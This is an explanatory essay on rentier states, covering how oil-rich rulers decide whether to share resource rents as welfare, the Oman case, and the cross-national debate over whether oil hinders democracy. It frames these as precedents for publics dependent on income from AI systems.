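# How secure is welfare paid from resource rents? Oil and mineral states as precedents for publics supported by AI income

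## Resource rents, welfare and bargaining power: the basic terms

Some governments fund themselves by selling oil, gas or minerals and need little tax or labour from their citizens. Some of these, including the Persian Gulf monarchies, have nonetheless given their citizens free schooling and medical care, cheap fuel, land, government jobs and sometimes cash. Other governments with large resource incomes have shared very little. We can use both groups to study whether people can live well for long when they depend on someone who does not need them.

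Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used these states as precedents. If machines come to do most of the work, income may go mainly to the owners of AI systems, chips and data centres, and most people may have to live on whatever share they receive. Citizens of oil states are already in a similar position, so their experience is one of the few sources of evidence.

### Economic rent

Economic rent is the income from owning something scarce, minus the cost of producing or extracting it. For example, Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state-controlled oil company, sold its crude for an average of $69.20 a barrel in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Running costs came to $3.51 a barrel, and the company spent about $8 a barrel more on wells and equipment. Subtracting both from the price leaves roughly $58. This figure is approximate because the costs are averages over oil and gas together,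 and a strict calculation would also subtract a normal return on the money invested, but most of the price is clearly rent.

A whole country's resource rent can be calculated the same way. The usual method, according to Our World in Data, is to subtract the average cost of producing a commodity from its price and multiply the difference by the quantity extracted. Governments collect their share of the rent as royalties, taxes on producers or profits from companies they own.

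*The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) begins its account with Adam Smith's point that high or low wages and profits cause high or low prices, whereas high or low rent is the effect of the price. The cost of producing a barrel of oil hardly moves when the price does, so a change in price changes the rent by nearly the same number of dollars. On 4 December 2026 Brent crude, the main international benchmark, settled at $91.63, according to AsiaOne's *Oil falls after US employment declines, crude inventories build* (2026). At that price and Aramco's 2025 costs, a barrel would yield about $80 of rent. The price is a third above Aramco's 2025 average, but the rent is almost 40% higher. At $40 a barrel, the price would be 42% lower than in 2025 and the rent about half its 2025 level.

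Saudi costs are unusually low, and a field with higher costs is more exposed to a fall in the oil price. A field with costs of $45 a barrel would earn about $24 of rent per barrel at the 2025 price and lose money at $40. The income of a government that lives on rent therefore changes by a larger percentage than the oil price does, and the difference is greatest where oil is expensive to extract.

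### The rentier state

The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the modern idea of the rentier state in a 1970 study of Iran. He meant a country that regularly receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. These rents included oil revenue and the fees ships pay to pass through the Suez Canal.

Most later writers use the definition from *The Rentier State*, a 1987 book edited by the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi and the political economist Giacomo Luciani. Beblawi set four conditions. Rents must predominate in the economy, since every economy has some. They must come from abroad. Only a few people can be involved in generating them, while the majority distributes or spends the proceeds. And the government must be the main recipient.

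The foreign origin of the money matters because a country cannot live on domestic rent alone. Somebody at home has to produce the income that pays it, and rent from abroad removes that need. The condition that only a few people generate the rent rules out some cases that look similar. A country that lives on foreign tourism to its beaches also profits from a gift of nature, but it is not a rentier state if most of its people work to earn the money. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, by Beblawi's figures, no more than 2 to 3% of the labour force produced and distributed the oil, which accounted for 60 to 80% of economic output and over 90% of government revenue. Luciani called this kind of state "allocative" because its main economic activity is distributing money that it did not have to raise at home.

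Later writers have broadened the concept. Malik (2017) argues that the literature overstates oil, and counts foreign aid, money sent home by emigrants and profits from government manipulation of the economy as rents too. That may be sensible for studying growth, but it obscures who receives the money first, which matters for the security of welfare. Governments receive oil royalties directly, whereas emigrants' earnings go to their families, and a government that wants some of that money has to offer incentives. Beblawi himself noted that governments in the Arab states without oil offered tax exemptions to attract it.

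*A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* (Daoud, 2026) gives a tighter definition, which requires only that the income be external, take little work to generate and go mainly to the government. By this definition, the returns on a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund often built from resource income) are also rents when the fund invests abroad. A ruler who replaces oil income with returns on foreign shares depends on citizens no more than before.

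A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents, usually paid from abroad, rather than from taxing its people. Which states qualify is a matter of judgement. Norway sells a great deal of oil but also taxes its people heavily, so it is not counted as one. The Gulf states are, even though several have introduced a value-added tax. Daoud puts the Gulf states' tax revenue at under 5% of economic output, compared with about 25% in advanced economies.

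### Taxes in exchange for representation

Much of the worry about rentier states rests on an argument about what taxation did for other states. Moore (2004), in *Revenues, State Formation, and the Quality of Governance in Developing Countries*, reconstructs this argument from histories of western Europe, especially Britain.

The argument starts with rulers who faced constant war and needed money to survive it. They could take the money by force, but people resisted and the collectors kept much of what they gathered. Or they could agree with representatives of the main taxpayers on the taxes and how to spend them. Agreed taxes were cheaper to collect and easier to predict. Taxpayers who had a say in policy paid more readily in an emergency, and their representatives had reason to watch for waste. Rulers also gained a stake in the prosperity of the people they taxed.

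All this required rulers to share power, which they seldom do willingly. Moore argues that they did so because the most attractive taxpayers could leave. A London merchant whom the king treated badly could set up in Amsterdam or Antwerp. Peasants could not take their land with them, and where revenue came mainly from farming, rulers were more inclined to tax harshly. Since peasants also paid taxes, payment alone did not give people a political voice; they also needed a credible ability to stop paying.

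Even the merchants risked having the king turn on them the arms they had voted to fund. In Britain, they may have been protected partly because the money went largely into a navy, and warships are poorly suited to repressing people on land. England also happened to have a parliament where merchants could bargain together, when each might otherwise have sought a private deal. Moore therefore warns that the theory is plausible but not well tested. It may reflect British luck as much as a general law.

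The rentier state argument is the same argument in reverse, and it has two versions that are easy to confuse. In Beblawi's version, people who pay virtually no tax are "far less demanding" about political participation. In Moore's, a government with a guaranteed income has little reason to listen to its citizens, and may find it more efficient to pay off the likely troublemakers and spend more on an army and intelligence service to keep the rest in line. Moore's version is more troubling for anyone who depends on the state, because the government could refuse citizens even if they demanded a great deal.

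Neither version always holds. Kuwait drew over 90% of its government income from oil in 2008 and had a 70% turnout in that year's lively parliamentary election (al Khouri 2008, *Kuwait*). But judging whether oil weakens political voice in general requires evidence from many countries.

### What citizens can withhold

Bargaining power here means what people can withhold, or threaten to do, to make a ruler keep providing welfare. Taxes are only one of the things they can withhold.

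| What citizens can withhold | Effect in a tax-funded state | Effect in a rentier state |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | The government runs short of money | Little, since citizens pay little |
| Labour | Output falls, and tax revenue with it | Little, unless the strikers produce the oil |
| Soldiers | The state struggles to defend itself | Rulers can hire foreigners or lean on a foreign ally |
| Votes | The government can lose office | The same, but only where elections decide who governs |
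| Quiet | Unrest damages the economy and may bring down the government | Unrest may bring down the government, and the rents go to whoever replaces it |
| Presence | Emigrants take skills and taxable income with them | Emigrants leave more rent for those who remain |

Rentier states can replace their citizens more fully than tax-funded states can. In the Gulf economies that Beblawi described, foreign workers did much of the productive work but were not part of the political community. Moore adds that a government needs few specialists to collect revenue from a mine or an oilfield, and may import them because foreigners are easier to control. Moore also notes that rulers who fear a coup often bring in foreign mercenaries for a similar reason.

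Labour keeps its bargaining power only in the production and transport of oil. Oil comes from a small number of sites and travels through pipelines and terminals that are easy to disrupt, so the few people who run them or live nearby can do a ruler great harm. Governments therefore guard the installations heavily. Most other citizens of an undemocratic rentier state can bargain mainly by threatening unrest. This is harder than withholding tax, which people can do by paying a little less or a little late. A threat of revolt works only if the ruler believes it, and carrying it out can get people killed.

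The last row of the table describes the opposite case from the merchants of London, whose departure cost the king money. An oil state's treasury may save money overall when a citizen who lives on state benefits leaves.

### Five tests of secure provision

Provision means everything the state gives its citizens: jobs, cheap energy, cash, food, housing, health care and schooling. Provision can be generous without being secure, and judging its security takes five tests.

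The first is level, or how much citizens get. This depends a good deal on rents per citizen, meaning a year's resource rents divided by the number of citizens. Dividing by the number of residents instead would be misleading. A country with $20 billion in yearly rents, 500,000 citizens and two million foreign workers has $40,000 to share out per citizen, but only $8,000 per resident.

Stability is how well welfare provision holds up when revenue falls. A government can cover the gap from savings, borrow, or cut spending. The order in which it cuts is good evidence of which groups it is afraid to disappoint.

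Coverage refers to who receives anything at all. The rents Beblawi described hardly reached the foreigners who kept the Gulf economies running, and restrictions on foreigners tightened as oil wealth grew in the 1970s. Greater wealth can improve provision for the people covered while making it harder for others to join them.

Benefits also differ in their conditions, meaning what people must do, or avoid doing, to keep them. Age is the only condition for a pension that the law guarantees to everyone over 65. If government employees lose their jobs for signing a petition, however, staying silent is a condition of employment, even if no contract mentions it.

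Finally, redress is what a person can do when provision shrinks or stops. Courts, elected legislatures and a free press all provide some. In the oil states of the 1980s, Beblawi saw public services mixed up with private favours from the ruler. Government budgets amounted to promises to spend, and governments asked almost nothing of citizens in return. But a citizen who has received a favour has no claim to the next one. Rents do not always rule out redress, however. In Kuwait, al Khouri noted, parliament called on ministers to testify about possible corruption, although the ruling family still had the final say in elite politics.

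A state can score high on one of these tests and low on another. Suppose a small oil state gives every citizen household a house, free hospital treatment and $3,000 a month. One month a widow's payment does not arrive. The ministry tells her it has taken her household off the list and gives no reason. No statute fixes the payment, no court hears complaints about it and no newspaper will print her letter. In a poorer country next door, another widow's state pension of $400 a month stops because of a clerk's mistake. She appeals to a tribunal, which orders the pension office to pay what it owes her. The oil state scores far higher on level but close to zero on redress. A survey of household incomes from the month before would have shown only the difference in level.

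## Why some rulers share resource income and others keep it

A ruler who lives on oil income can do without citizens' taxes and most of their labour. Scholars disagree about how such a ruler will treat the public. Some expect neglect, because the ruler gains little from a healthy and educated population, while others expect generosity, because oil money makes it cheap to keep people quiet.

### Two opposed predictions

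Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004) modelled a kleptocracy, a government whose rulers use it to enrich themselves. The ruler in their model survives by dividing potential opponents and bribing whichever group a challenger needs, and resource income helps to pay the bribes. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, point out that a small elite with resource income can get rich without a productive economy at home, so it has little reason to provide welfare.

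Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, give a more detailed model. Their ruler depends on a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps the ruler in office. This may be a few dozen officers and relatives in a dictatorship or half the voters in a democracy. The ruler can spend on private rewards for the coalition or on public goods, which benefit everyone, but income has to cover both:

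R + N × r × φ(g) ≥ p × g + W × z

R is income that requires no work from citizens, such as oil rents or foreign aid. N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate and φ(g) is what each taxpayer produces, which rises with the quantity of public goods, g. On the right, p is the price of public goods, and each of the W coalition members receives z in private rewards. The ruler keeps the rest. Healthier and better-informed people pay more tax, so a ruler without oil has some reason to provide public goods even in quiet times, but a ruler with a large R depends less on that tax.

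Public goods also affect the danger of revolt. They make people more content, but some of them, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, help people to organise. A ruler who fears revolt can provide more public goods to make people less willing to rebel, or cut them to make organising harder. In a numerical example with 10,000 people, a ruler with fewer than 39 supporters faces no credible revolt because the public cannot organise one. A ruler with between 39 and 494 supporters does best by cutting public goods, and one with 494 to 662 does best by increasing them. Above 662, people already receive enough that they would rather not rebel. In most of the simulations, more oil income widened the range of supporter numbers in which cutting was the better choice.

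On this account, a threat of revolt makes an oil dictator less generous. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Where unrest was rising and the government had the narrowest base, extra oil revenue or aid worth 10% of economic output was associated with a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation in public goods five years later. But the test is better evidence about political freedom than about welfare, because their index of public goods consists of civil liberties, the number of radios, the number of general strikes and whether the government reported its tax revenue. It doesn't include schools or hospitals, and they say in a footnote that health measures depend much less on oil and aid.

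Rentier state theorists expect the opposite. They describe oil governments that practise co-optation, which means buying acquiescence with benefits instead of forcing it or sharing power. Eibl and Hertog object that these theorists treat welfare as an almost automatic result of oil income and hardly explain why a ruler would choose to pay for it.

Most studies find that resource rents are associated with lower social spending or worse health and education, but most of them compare oil states with other countries that have the same economic output per head. Because oil raises output directly, a newly rich oil state is compared with countries that took generations to industrialise, and its schools look bad beside theirs. A few studies avoid this comparison and find that resources improve health and education. Both results are averages, so neither explains why some oil states build hospitals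 and others do not.

### When sharing pays

Both predictions can be right. Suppose, for example, that a ruler has revenue of 100 and that welfare for the public would cost 20. The ruler's expected payoff is the chance of staying in power multiplied by the revenue left after any welfare spending.

If the public is close to revolt, welfare might raise the ruler's chance of survival from 0.70 to 0.95. Sharing then yields 0.95 × 80 = 76, and keeping everything yields 0.70 × 100 = 70. If the ruler is already fairly safe, welfare might raise the chance only from 0.95 to 0.97, even if the public is just as poor. Sharing then yields 0.97 × 80 = 77.6, and keeping everything yields 0.95 × 100 = 95.

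| Ruler's situation | Chance of survival without and with welfare | Payoff from keeping | Payoff from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and threatened (revenue 100) | 0.70 and 0.95 | 70 | 76 |
| Rich and safe (revenue 100) | 0.95 and 0.97 | 95 | 77.6 |
| Poor and threatened (revenue 40) | 0.70 and 0.95 | 28 | 19 |

The last row shows why a threat may do little for the public in a country without oil. Welfare would cost the ruler 20, half of a revenue of 40, which is more than the extra safety is worth.

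In general, a ruler gains by sharing if welfare multiplies the chance of survival by more than revenue ÷ (revenue − cost of welfare). With revenue of 100 and a cost of 20, the threshold is 1.25. A ruler whose chance of survival already exceeds 0.80 cannot gain by sharing, because even raising it to 1 would multiply it by less than 1.25. If revenue rises to 1,000 and welfare still costs 20, the threshold falls to about 1.02, and even the safe ruler gains slightly by sharing (an expected 950.6 against 950). This is one reason to expect better provision where rents per citizen are very high. The same calculation would apply to a ruler living on AI income.

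The example leaves out what happens to rulers after they lose power. A ruler who expects prison or death will pay more for safety than these payoffs imply. It also leaves out other ways to buy safety. If police costing 10 would raise the threatened ruler's chance of survival from 0.70 to 0.90, repression would give a payoff of 81, more than welfare would.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Eibl and Hertog begin their study by comparing Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource rents, slightly above $8,000 a year per head between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, when each came under an autocrat who would rule for decades. In Oman, under Sultan Qaboos, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, under Teodoro Obiang, it fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan African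 average of 89. Obiang's small entourage monopolised the oil wealth, and the state hardly existed outside the security services.

The comparison is inexact. The rents are per resident, and Oman has many foreign workers, so it had more to spend per citizen. Equatorial Guinea's oil boom began only in the mid-1990s, so Obiang had no great wealth to share for most of the period. Eibl and Hertog also label the figure for Oman "child mortality" and the one for Equatorial Guinea "infant mortality". If the second covers only babies, the real gap is wider. But these differences don't explain why more than one in ten children in Equatorial Guinea were still dying young in 2010, after some 15 years of large oil income.

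Such different results from similar revenue suggest that the two rulers saw different benefits in sharing. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers provide broad welfare when they face a centre-seeking threat, an organised mass movement that aims to take over the national government. They do not examine Equatorial Guinea's politics in detail, so the comparison illustrates the puzzle but does not test their explanation.

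### Which threats lead to welfare

Each part of the definition matters. Rivals within the elite are few, and a ruler can buy them off individually with contracts and posts. An organisation can recruit, learn and choose its targets, while a riot soon passes. Separatists want to leave the state, so better schools across the country seldom win them over. Governments more often use force against them or withdraw services from their region as punishment. A movement trying to take the capital competes for the support of the whole population, and a ruler can weaken it by giving people some of what the movement promises.

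Cammett, Diwan and Leber (2019), in *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?*, use a more general rule called the proportionality principle. Rulers allocate benefits in proportion to how much violence or danger each group could cause. This is discouraging for anyone who is poor and unorganised, because the rule takes no account of need. They add that high rents per head reduce the threat, since people who already receive large transfers have little to gain from a risky rebellion.

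Unlike elections, welfare leaves the ruler in control of the government. It also avoids the risks of repression, which can fail if soldiers refuse to shoot or can turn a small revolt into a large one. But an oil-rich ruler can use both welfare and repression. In the example above, suppose that police and welfare together, at a cost of 30, would raise the chance of survival to 0.99. With revenue of 100, paying for both yields only 69.3. With revenue of 300, it yields 267.3, slightly more than welfare alone (266) or police alone (261). Eibl and Hertog find that repression increased after threats of every type, in oil states and elsewhere, which makes their results easier to reconcile with those of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith.

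Rulers may also use fear instead of welfare to win support. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), appealing to citizens' worries about security costs Gulf governments less than handing out material benefits. This gives them an incentive to exaggerate or invent threats, although they often cannot control the tensions that follow.

### How Oman's government began to share

Companies found oil in Oman in the mid-1960s, when the country was one of the poorest in the region and few of its people could read. Sultan Said bin Taimur was determined to stay out of debt and stalled the few health and education projects he had begun. In 1968, as oil revenue grew, he budgeted 75% of spending for defence, 1.3% for health and 0.8% for education. By the time he fell from power, the country had two small hospitals for about a million people, according to Anglim (2023) in *Securing Oman for Development*.

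The revolt began in 1965 in the southern region of Dhofar. Three years later the rebels adopted Marxism and set out to liberate all of Oman and the neighbouring sheikhdoms, so a regional rebellion became a threat to the government's rule over the whole country. Their main grievance was that Oman stayed poor while its oil income grew and its neighbours prospered. Hunger and the promise of progress drew in more ordinary fighters than Marxism did.

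Said still refused to spend. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." In terms of the payoff example, he thought welfare would lower his chance of survival. His reasoning resembled that of the ruler in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, who cuts public goods to stop people from organising.

Others in the elite disagreed. In August 1968 the interior minister told British diplomats that the country needed to develop much faster, and the sultan's son Qaboos complained in private that his father had lost touch with the people. In 1969 a second movement began to organise discontented young people across the country. That December the British consul general doubted that Said could survive beyond 1971. When the new movement attacked the armed forces in northern Oman in 1970, Qaboos and his British backers moved against the sultan.

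Critics had often attacked Sultan Said of Muscat and Oman for refusing to spend oil revenue of about £35 million a year on development, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Deposed Sultan In London Hospital*. His son Qaboos took power on 23 July 1970. The British correspondence in the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive's *Muscat and Oman* (1970) discusses a possible palace coup, a communications blackout until the royal family had chosen Qaboos, and ways to avoid handing him back to his father if the plan failed. Four days after Qaboos took power, NZPA-Reuter reported that Said was recovering from bullet wounds under British guard.

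Within days Qaboos ordered new schools, health facilities and water supplies. Government spending rose from 20.6 million rials to 46 million in 1971, but this was only 92% of revenue. It rose by another 70% in 1972, when more than 40% went to development, including schools and hospitals. Pupil numbers rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of that year. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics rose from 13 to 29.

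Military spending grew at the same time. By 1975 defence and security took 45% of a total budget of more than 500 million rials. Iran had sent military help from late 1972, and by 1976 the government had defeated the rebels in Dhofar. British dispatches credited the new civilian services with winning Dhofaris back as early as 1970, and the ambassador later praised the sultan's generosity to rebels who changed sides. But Qaboos used welfare, amnesty and a much stronger army together, so Oman's victory cannot show how much welfare contributed. The archives are better evidence of his motive, because British officials recorded that he saw rapid development as important to his state's stability.

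This case also qualifies the theory, because Said faced the same movement as his son but gave the public almost nothing for five years. Provision improved only after people with the power to remove him came to see the threat differently.

### The test across countries

Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern worldwide. They measured threat with Varieties of Democracy, a dataset in which experts score political conditions in each country. The experts rate movements against the political system from 0 to 4, where 3 means a substantial danger to the regime. Eibl and Hertog counted a threat from the first year with a score of at least 3. They classed leftist, rightist and religious movements as centre-seeking, and separatist movements separately. They counted a country as oil-rich if it had consistently received at least $500 per head in oil rents and had started production before 2000.

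Their main method, generalised synthetic control, estimates what would have happened in a threatened country without the threat. It extracts the trends shared by countries that faced no such threat, then uses the years before the threat to measure how closely the threatened country followed each trend. From this it projects the country's later outcomes and subtracts the projection from what happened. If secondary enrolment reached 50% and the projection was 35%, for example, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points. Eibl and Hertog required at least ten years of data before each threat and followed countries for 15 years after it.

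The table gives their average estimates. The equality scores run from 0 to 4 and measure the extent to which everyone can get good basic health care or schooling. An asterisk marks results that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

| Threat and type of country | Health equality | Education equality | Primary enrolment (points) | Secondary enrolment (points) | Threatened countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
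| Centre-seeking, oil-rich | +0.25* | +0.22* | +9.7* | +15.0* | 7 to 16 |
| Centre-seeking, oil-poor | −0.01 | −0.09 | −5.9* | −0.5 | 8 to 16 |
| Separatist, oil-rich | +0.06 | +0.36* | −8.9* | +0.4 | 3 to 5 |
| Separatist, oil-poor | +0.05 | −0.12* | +11.5* | −5.5* | 4 to 7 |

Only oil-rich countries with centre-seeking threats improved on all four measures. Their 15-point gain in secondary enrolment is large, and secondary schooling is a demanding test because it costs a government much more than primary schooling. But the gain is based on only nine threatened countries.

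The results for primary schooling are mixed. The largest gain in primary enrolment is in oil-poor countries with separatist movements, where the theory predicts harm, but that estimate is based on four countries. Even poor countries have enrolled nearly all young children, which leaves little room for improvement. The primary-school projections also fitted the years before the threat least well.

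Eibl and Hertog repeated the analysis with a second method, which compares changes in threatened countries with changes elsewhere and lets the effect of threat vary with oil rents. The benefits for health equality, education equality and secondary enrolment again grew with oil income, while primary enrolment showed no clear pattern. The coefficients imply that secondary enrolment rose by about 8 points at Oman's level of rents and about 5 points at $500 per head, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

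The pattern holds for leftist movements, which usually demand redistribution, but not clearly for religious or fascist ones, although there are few such cases. It also disappears when Eibl and Hertog replace oil rents with mineral rents and aid. Those incomes are much smaller, so any effect may be too small for their method to detect.

### Was it British pressure?

Oman's welfare state might owe more to Britain than to the revolt. Gardner's *Defense Sales and British Security Assistance to Oman, 1975–81* says that Qaboos would not have become ruler in 1970 without British support. Al-Bab's *A very British coup* (2009), an account of a BBC radio investigation, reports that British forces in Oman had instructions to "switch allegiance" if his coup succeeded. British advisers had pressed for schools and hospitals for years, and they stayed influential after the coup.

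British influence had limits, though. *The making of a client* (2026), a study of Qaboos's education, finds that his father shaped it far more than British officials did, and that the officials' interest came and went. After the coup, Qaboos himself repeatedly asked for development projects. The British had also failed for years to persuade Said, so their advice alone was not enough.

Other Gulf monarchies are a better check. Saudi Arabia was never a British protectorate, but it too faced Arab nationalist plots. In 1962 Crown Prince Faisal promised better welfare and political reform. He later cut the royal family's allowances and delivered the welfare, but not the reform. In Bahrain, more than half of government spending went to health and education by 1964, yet serious unrest kept returning, so welfare does not always prevent it. In the worldwide data, Eibl and Hertog get much the same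 results when they leave out governments that relied on foreign support.

### Problems of measurement

Bad schools and hospitals may themselves provoke a revolt and then improve for other reasons, which would make the threat look like the cause. The comparison with earlier trends reduces this problem, as does a check in which Eibl and Hertog dated each threat two years early and found no effect. Oil may also change how often threats arise. *Rethinking the Conflict "Resource Curse"* (Paine, 2016) argues that oil wealth prevents civil wars over control of the central government. If so, the pressure that makes rulers share may be rarer in the states best able to afford it. However, most of the threats in Eibl and Hertog's data fell short of civil war.

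Studies may disagree partly because they use different measures. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith counted a rise in demonstrations, riots, strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions as a threat, whether or not a lasting organisation was behind it. Mazaheri (2017), whose work Eibl and Hertog discuss, studied year-to-year changes and found that oil was associated with more welfare during peaceful protests and less during violent ones. Fighting can close schools in the short run even if the government later builds more of them.

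School enrolment and access to health care are also imperfect measures of what governments spend on welfare. They depend on parents, teachers and foreign donors as well as rulers, and they omit government jobs and cheap fuel, which are a large part of welfare provision in the Gulf. Spending records are too patchy for a worldwide test. In the few countries that have them, Eibl and Hertog find that oil-rich rulers facing threats from groups seeking to take over the central government devoted the most resources to welfare, which fits their argument.

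### Why welfare can outlast the threat

Oman's government went on providing generous services even though the country's leftist movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s. Eibl and Hertog argue that withdrawing welfare is itself dangerous, because it gives scattered opponents a common cause. The simple payoff calculation, on which a ruler whom nobody threatens should stop paying, leaves out this danger.

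Suppose a ruler who had never provided welfare would now have a 0.95 chance of survival, but one who abolished an existing programme would have a 0.75 chance. Keeping the programme yields 0.97 × 80 = 77.6, and abolishing it yields 0.75 × 100 = 75. The ruler would not start a programme in such calm conditions but does better to keep an existing one. Citizens who won benefits in a dangerous decade may therefore keep them long afterwards.

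It is hard to say how long rulers keep sharing income after a threat has passed. Eibl and Hertog count a country as threatened in every year after a movement first becomes dangerous, even if the movement later collapses, so their estimates do not isolate the later period. In Oman, revenue rose rapidly while Qaboos was building the new services, and he could expand them without giving up much himself.

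The risk of a backlash also protects some benefits better than others. Abolishing free hospitals overnight would give everyone a reason to protest at the same time. A government runs less risk of mass protest if it lets salaries fall behind prices or offers fewer jobs to each new group of school leavers. Gulf rulers have made both sudden and gradual cuts since oil prices fell in 2014.

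## Whether living on rents weakens citizens' political voice

Citizens can resist slow cuts more easily where they can vote the government out. Rentier state theory predicts that few oil states will give citizens that power, because a government that does not need their taxes has little reason to bargain with them. Political scientists have tested this prediction on worldwide data since 2001 and still disagree, mostly about what to compare oil states with.

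### The first worldwide test

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether oil predicted how democratic a state would be five years later, using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured oil by fuel exports as a percentage of economic output. He allowed for the state's earlier score, income per head, the Muslim share of its population, the year, and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies.

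A one-standard-deviation increase in oil dependence lowered the democracy score by about half a point. A state as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria lost about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This fits the theory, since farming yields little rent, employs many people and earns money mostly for private producers. When Ross accounted for the Arabian Peninsula being unusually undemocratic, the oil effect shrank by about 60% but remained statistically significant.

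Ross also tested how oil might hinder democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and business taxes became more democratic, and controlling for taxes reduced the oil effect by 17%. Government spending accounted for 7% of the effect and military spending for 6%. The data therefore support the idea that governments exchange representation for taxes, but this explains only a modest part of the oil effect. Taxes from two or three years earlier made no clear difference, so if taxation does affect democracy, it does so quickly.

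Ross maintained the main claim in his 2012 book *The Oil Curse*. His review *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) makes a narrower claim, that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. This could be true even if oil does no harm to existing democracies.

### Comparing a country with its own past

Oil states may differ from other countries in ways that no dataset records. Suppose a country has a weak government that fosters neither industry nor democracy. Oil will dominate its exports because the country produces little else, and in a comparison across countries, oil will appear to have caused the lack of democracy.

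Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, built datasets reaching back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time. Venezuela's geography and colonial history, for example, are the same before and after an oil boom, so they cannot explain a change in its politics. Haber and Menaldo found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. In their main model, which covers 163 countries, more oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

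They also graphed the histories of 53 countries that relied on resources. Andersen and Ross (2014), who reanalysed the data in *The Big Oil Change*, report that the graphs showed democracy falling as resource income rose in 8 countries, the two rising together in 19, and no clear pattern in the other 26.

Ross had reported the same problem in a 2001 footnote: oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. But this is weak evidence against an effect, because most oil states stayed dependent on oil throughout the 27 years he studied, and this method has trouble detecting an effect when a country's dependence hardly changes.

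### What happened after the 1970s

Andersen and Ross accepted much of Haber and Menaldo's method but objected to treating two centuries as one period. Mexico became the first country to produce $100 worth of oil per person in 1918. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies, often called the Seven Sisters, kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. Governments then renegotiated the contracts or seized the companies' assets, a process that peaked between 1973 and 1976. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

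They used Haber and Menaldo's own data to compare how often countries became democratic before and after this change.

| Oil income that counts as a producer | Period | Yearly chance of becoming democratic: other countries | Yearly chance of becoming democratic: producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100 per person | 1940–80 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| Over $100 per person | 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| Over $500 per person | 1940–80 | 1.66% | 1.90% |
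| Over $500 per person | 1981–2002 | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Over the 22 years from 1981 to 2002, a steady yearly rate of 3.70% implies a 56% chance of becoming democratic at some point, and 1.56% implies 29%. For the larger producers, the chance was about 15%.

Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, so oil can look harmless in any one country's history. But other countries democratised much more. Oil seems to have helped rulers avoid much of a worldwide wave of democratisation, rather than take away rights that people already had.

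The size of the effect is less certain. Andersen and Ross include the change in models that also compare each country with itself. When they date the change to 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a 0–100 democracy score by 1 point over five years, and when they date it to 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. The larger figure is close to the half point out of ten that Ross found in 2001 for a typical step up in oil dependence. Both figures may be too low, because the models mix dictatorships with democracies, and other studies find that oil has no average effect on democracies.

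Andersen and Ross think oil hindered democracy because governments controlled the rents, but they say they cannot prove this without better records of the nationalisations. Oil prices also jumped in the 1970s, so governments gained a larger share of a much larger sum at about the same time. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger to citizens comes from the ruler owning the rents. Oil-rich countries where the profits went to someone else were no less likely than others to become democratic.

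### The country that would have existed without oil

Rich countries tend to be more democratic, so most of these studies control for income per head. Michael Herb, a political scientist who studies the Gulf, pointed out in 2005 that this creates a problem, because oil itself raises income. The studies compare an oil state with equally rich countries, but without oil it would have been much poorer and probably less democratic too.

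We can see how much this matters from an example in Ross's 2001 article. A country has 20 million people, an income of $1,720 per head and no oil exports. It then begins to export $10 billion of oil a year, which raises income to $2,220 per head and makes oil 22.5% of output. Ross's estimates give two effects on its democracy score:

Effect of oil: −0.0346 × 22.5 = −0.78

Effect of higher income: 0.922 × ln(2,220 ÷ 1,720) = +0.24

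An equally rich country without oil would score 0.78 points higher than the country in Ross's example. But without oil, that country would have an income of $1,720 and score only 0.54 points higher, which is the figure Ross gives. His estimate that a state like Kuwait loses 1.5 points, however, compares it with an equally rich country without oil. If oil makes up 45% of output and the rest of the economy would have been the same size without it, the loss falls by about a third, to about 1 point.

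Herb looked for both good and bad effects of rents and found no consistent support for a harmful net effect, according to the abstract reproduced in Emirates Economist's *Does the rentier state stifle democracy?* (2005). He found that a country's democracy score was closely related to its neighbours' scores. But that relationship could partly reflect the effects of oil, because ten of the fifteen most oil-dependent states on Ross's list are in the Middle East and North Africa. If oil does harm democracy, it has probably lowered the neighbours' scores as well.

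Another difficulty is that Ross measured oil as a share of the economy. Herb (2017), in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse*, argues that this share measures poverty as much as rent, because it is large wherever people produce little besides oil. On Ross's index Kuwait scores 46% and Nigeria 45%, although Kuwait is among the world's richest countries in rent per person and Nigeria is near the bottom of the oil exporters. Herb also doubts that rents of $300 and $30,000 per person affect politics in the same way. Andersen and Ross avoid confusing poverty with rent by using oil income per person.

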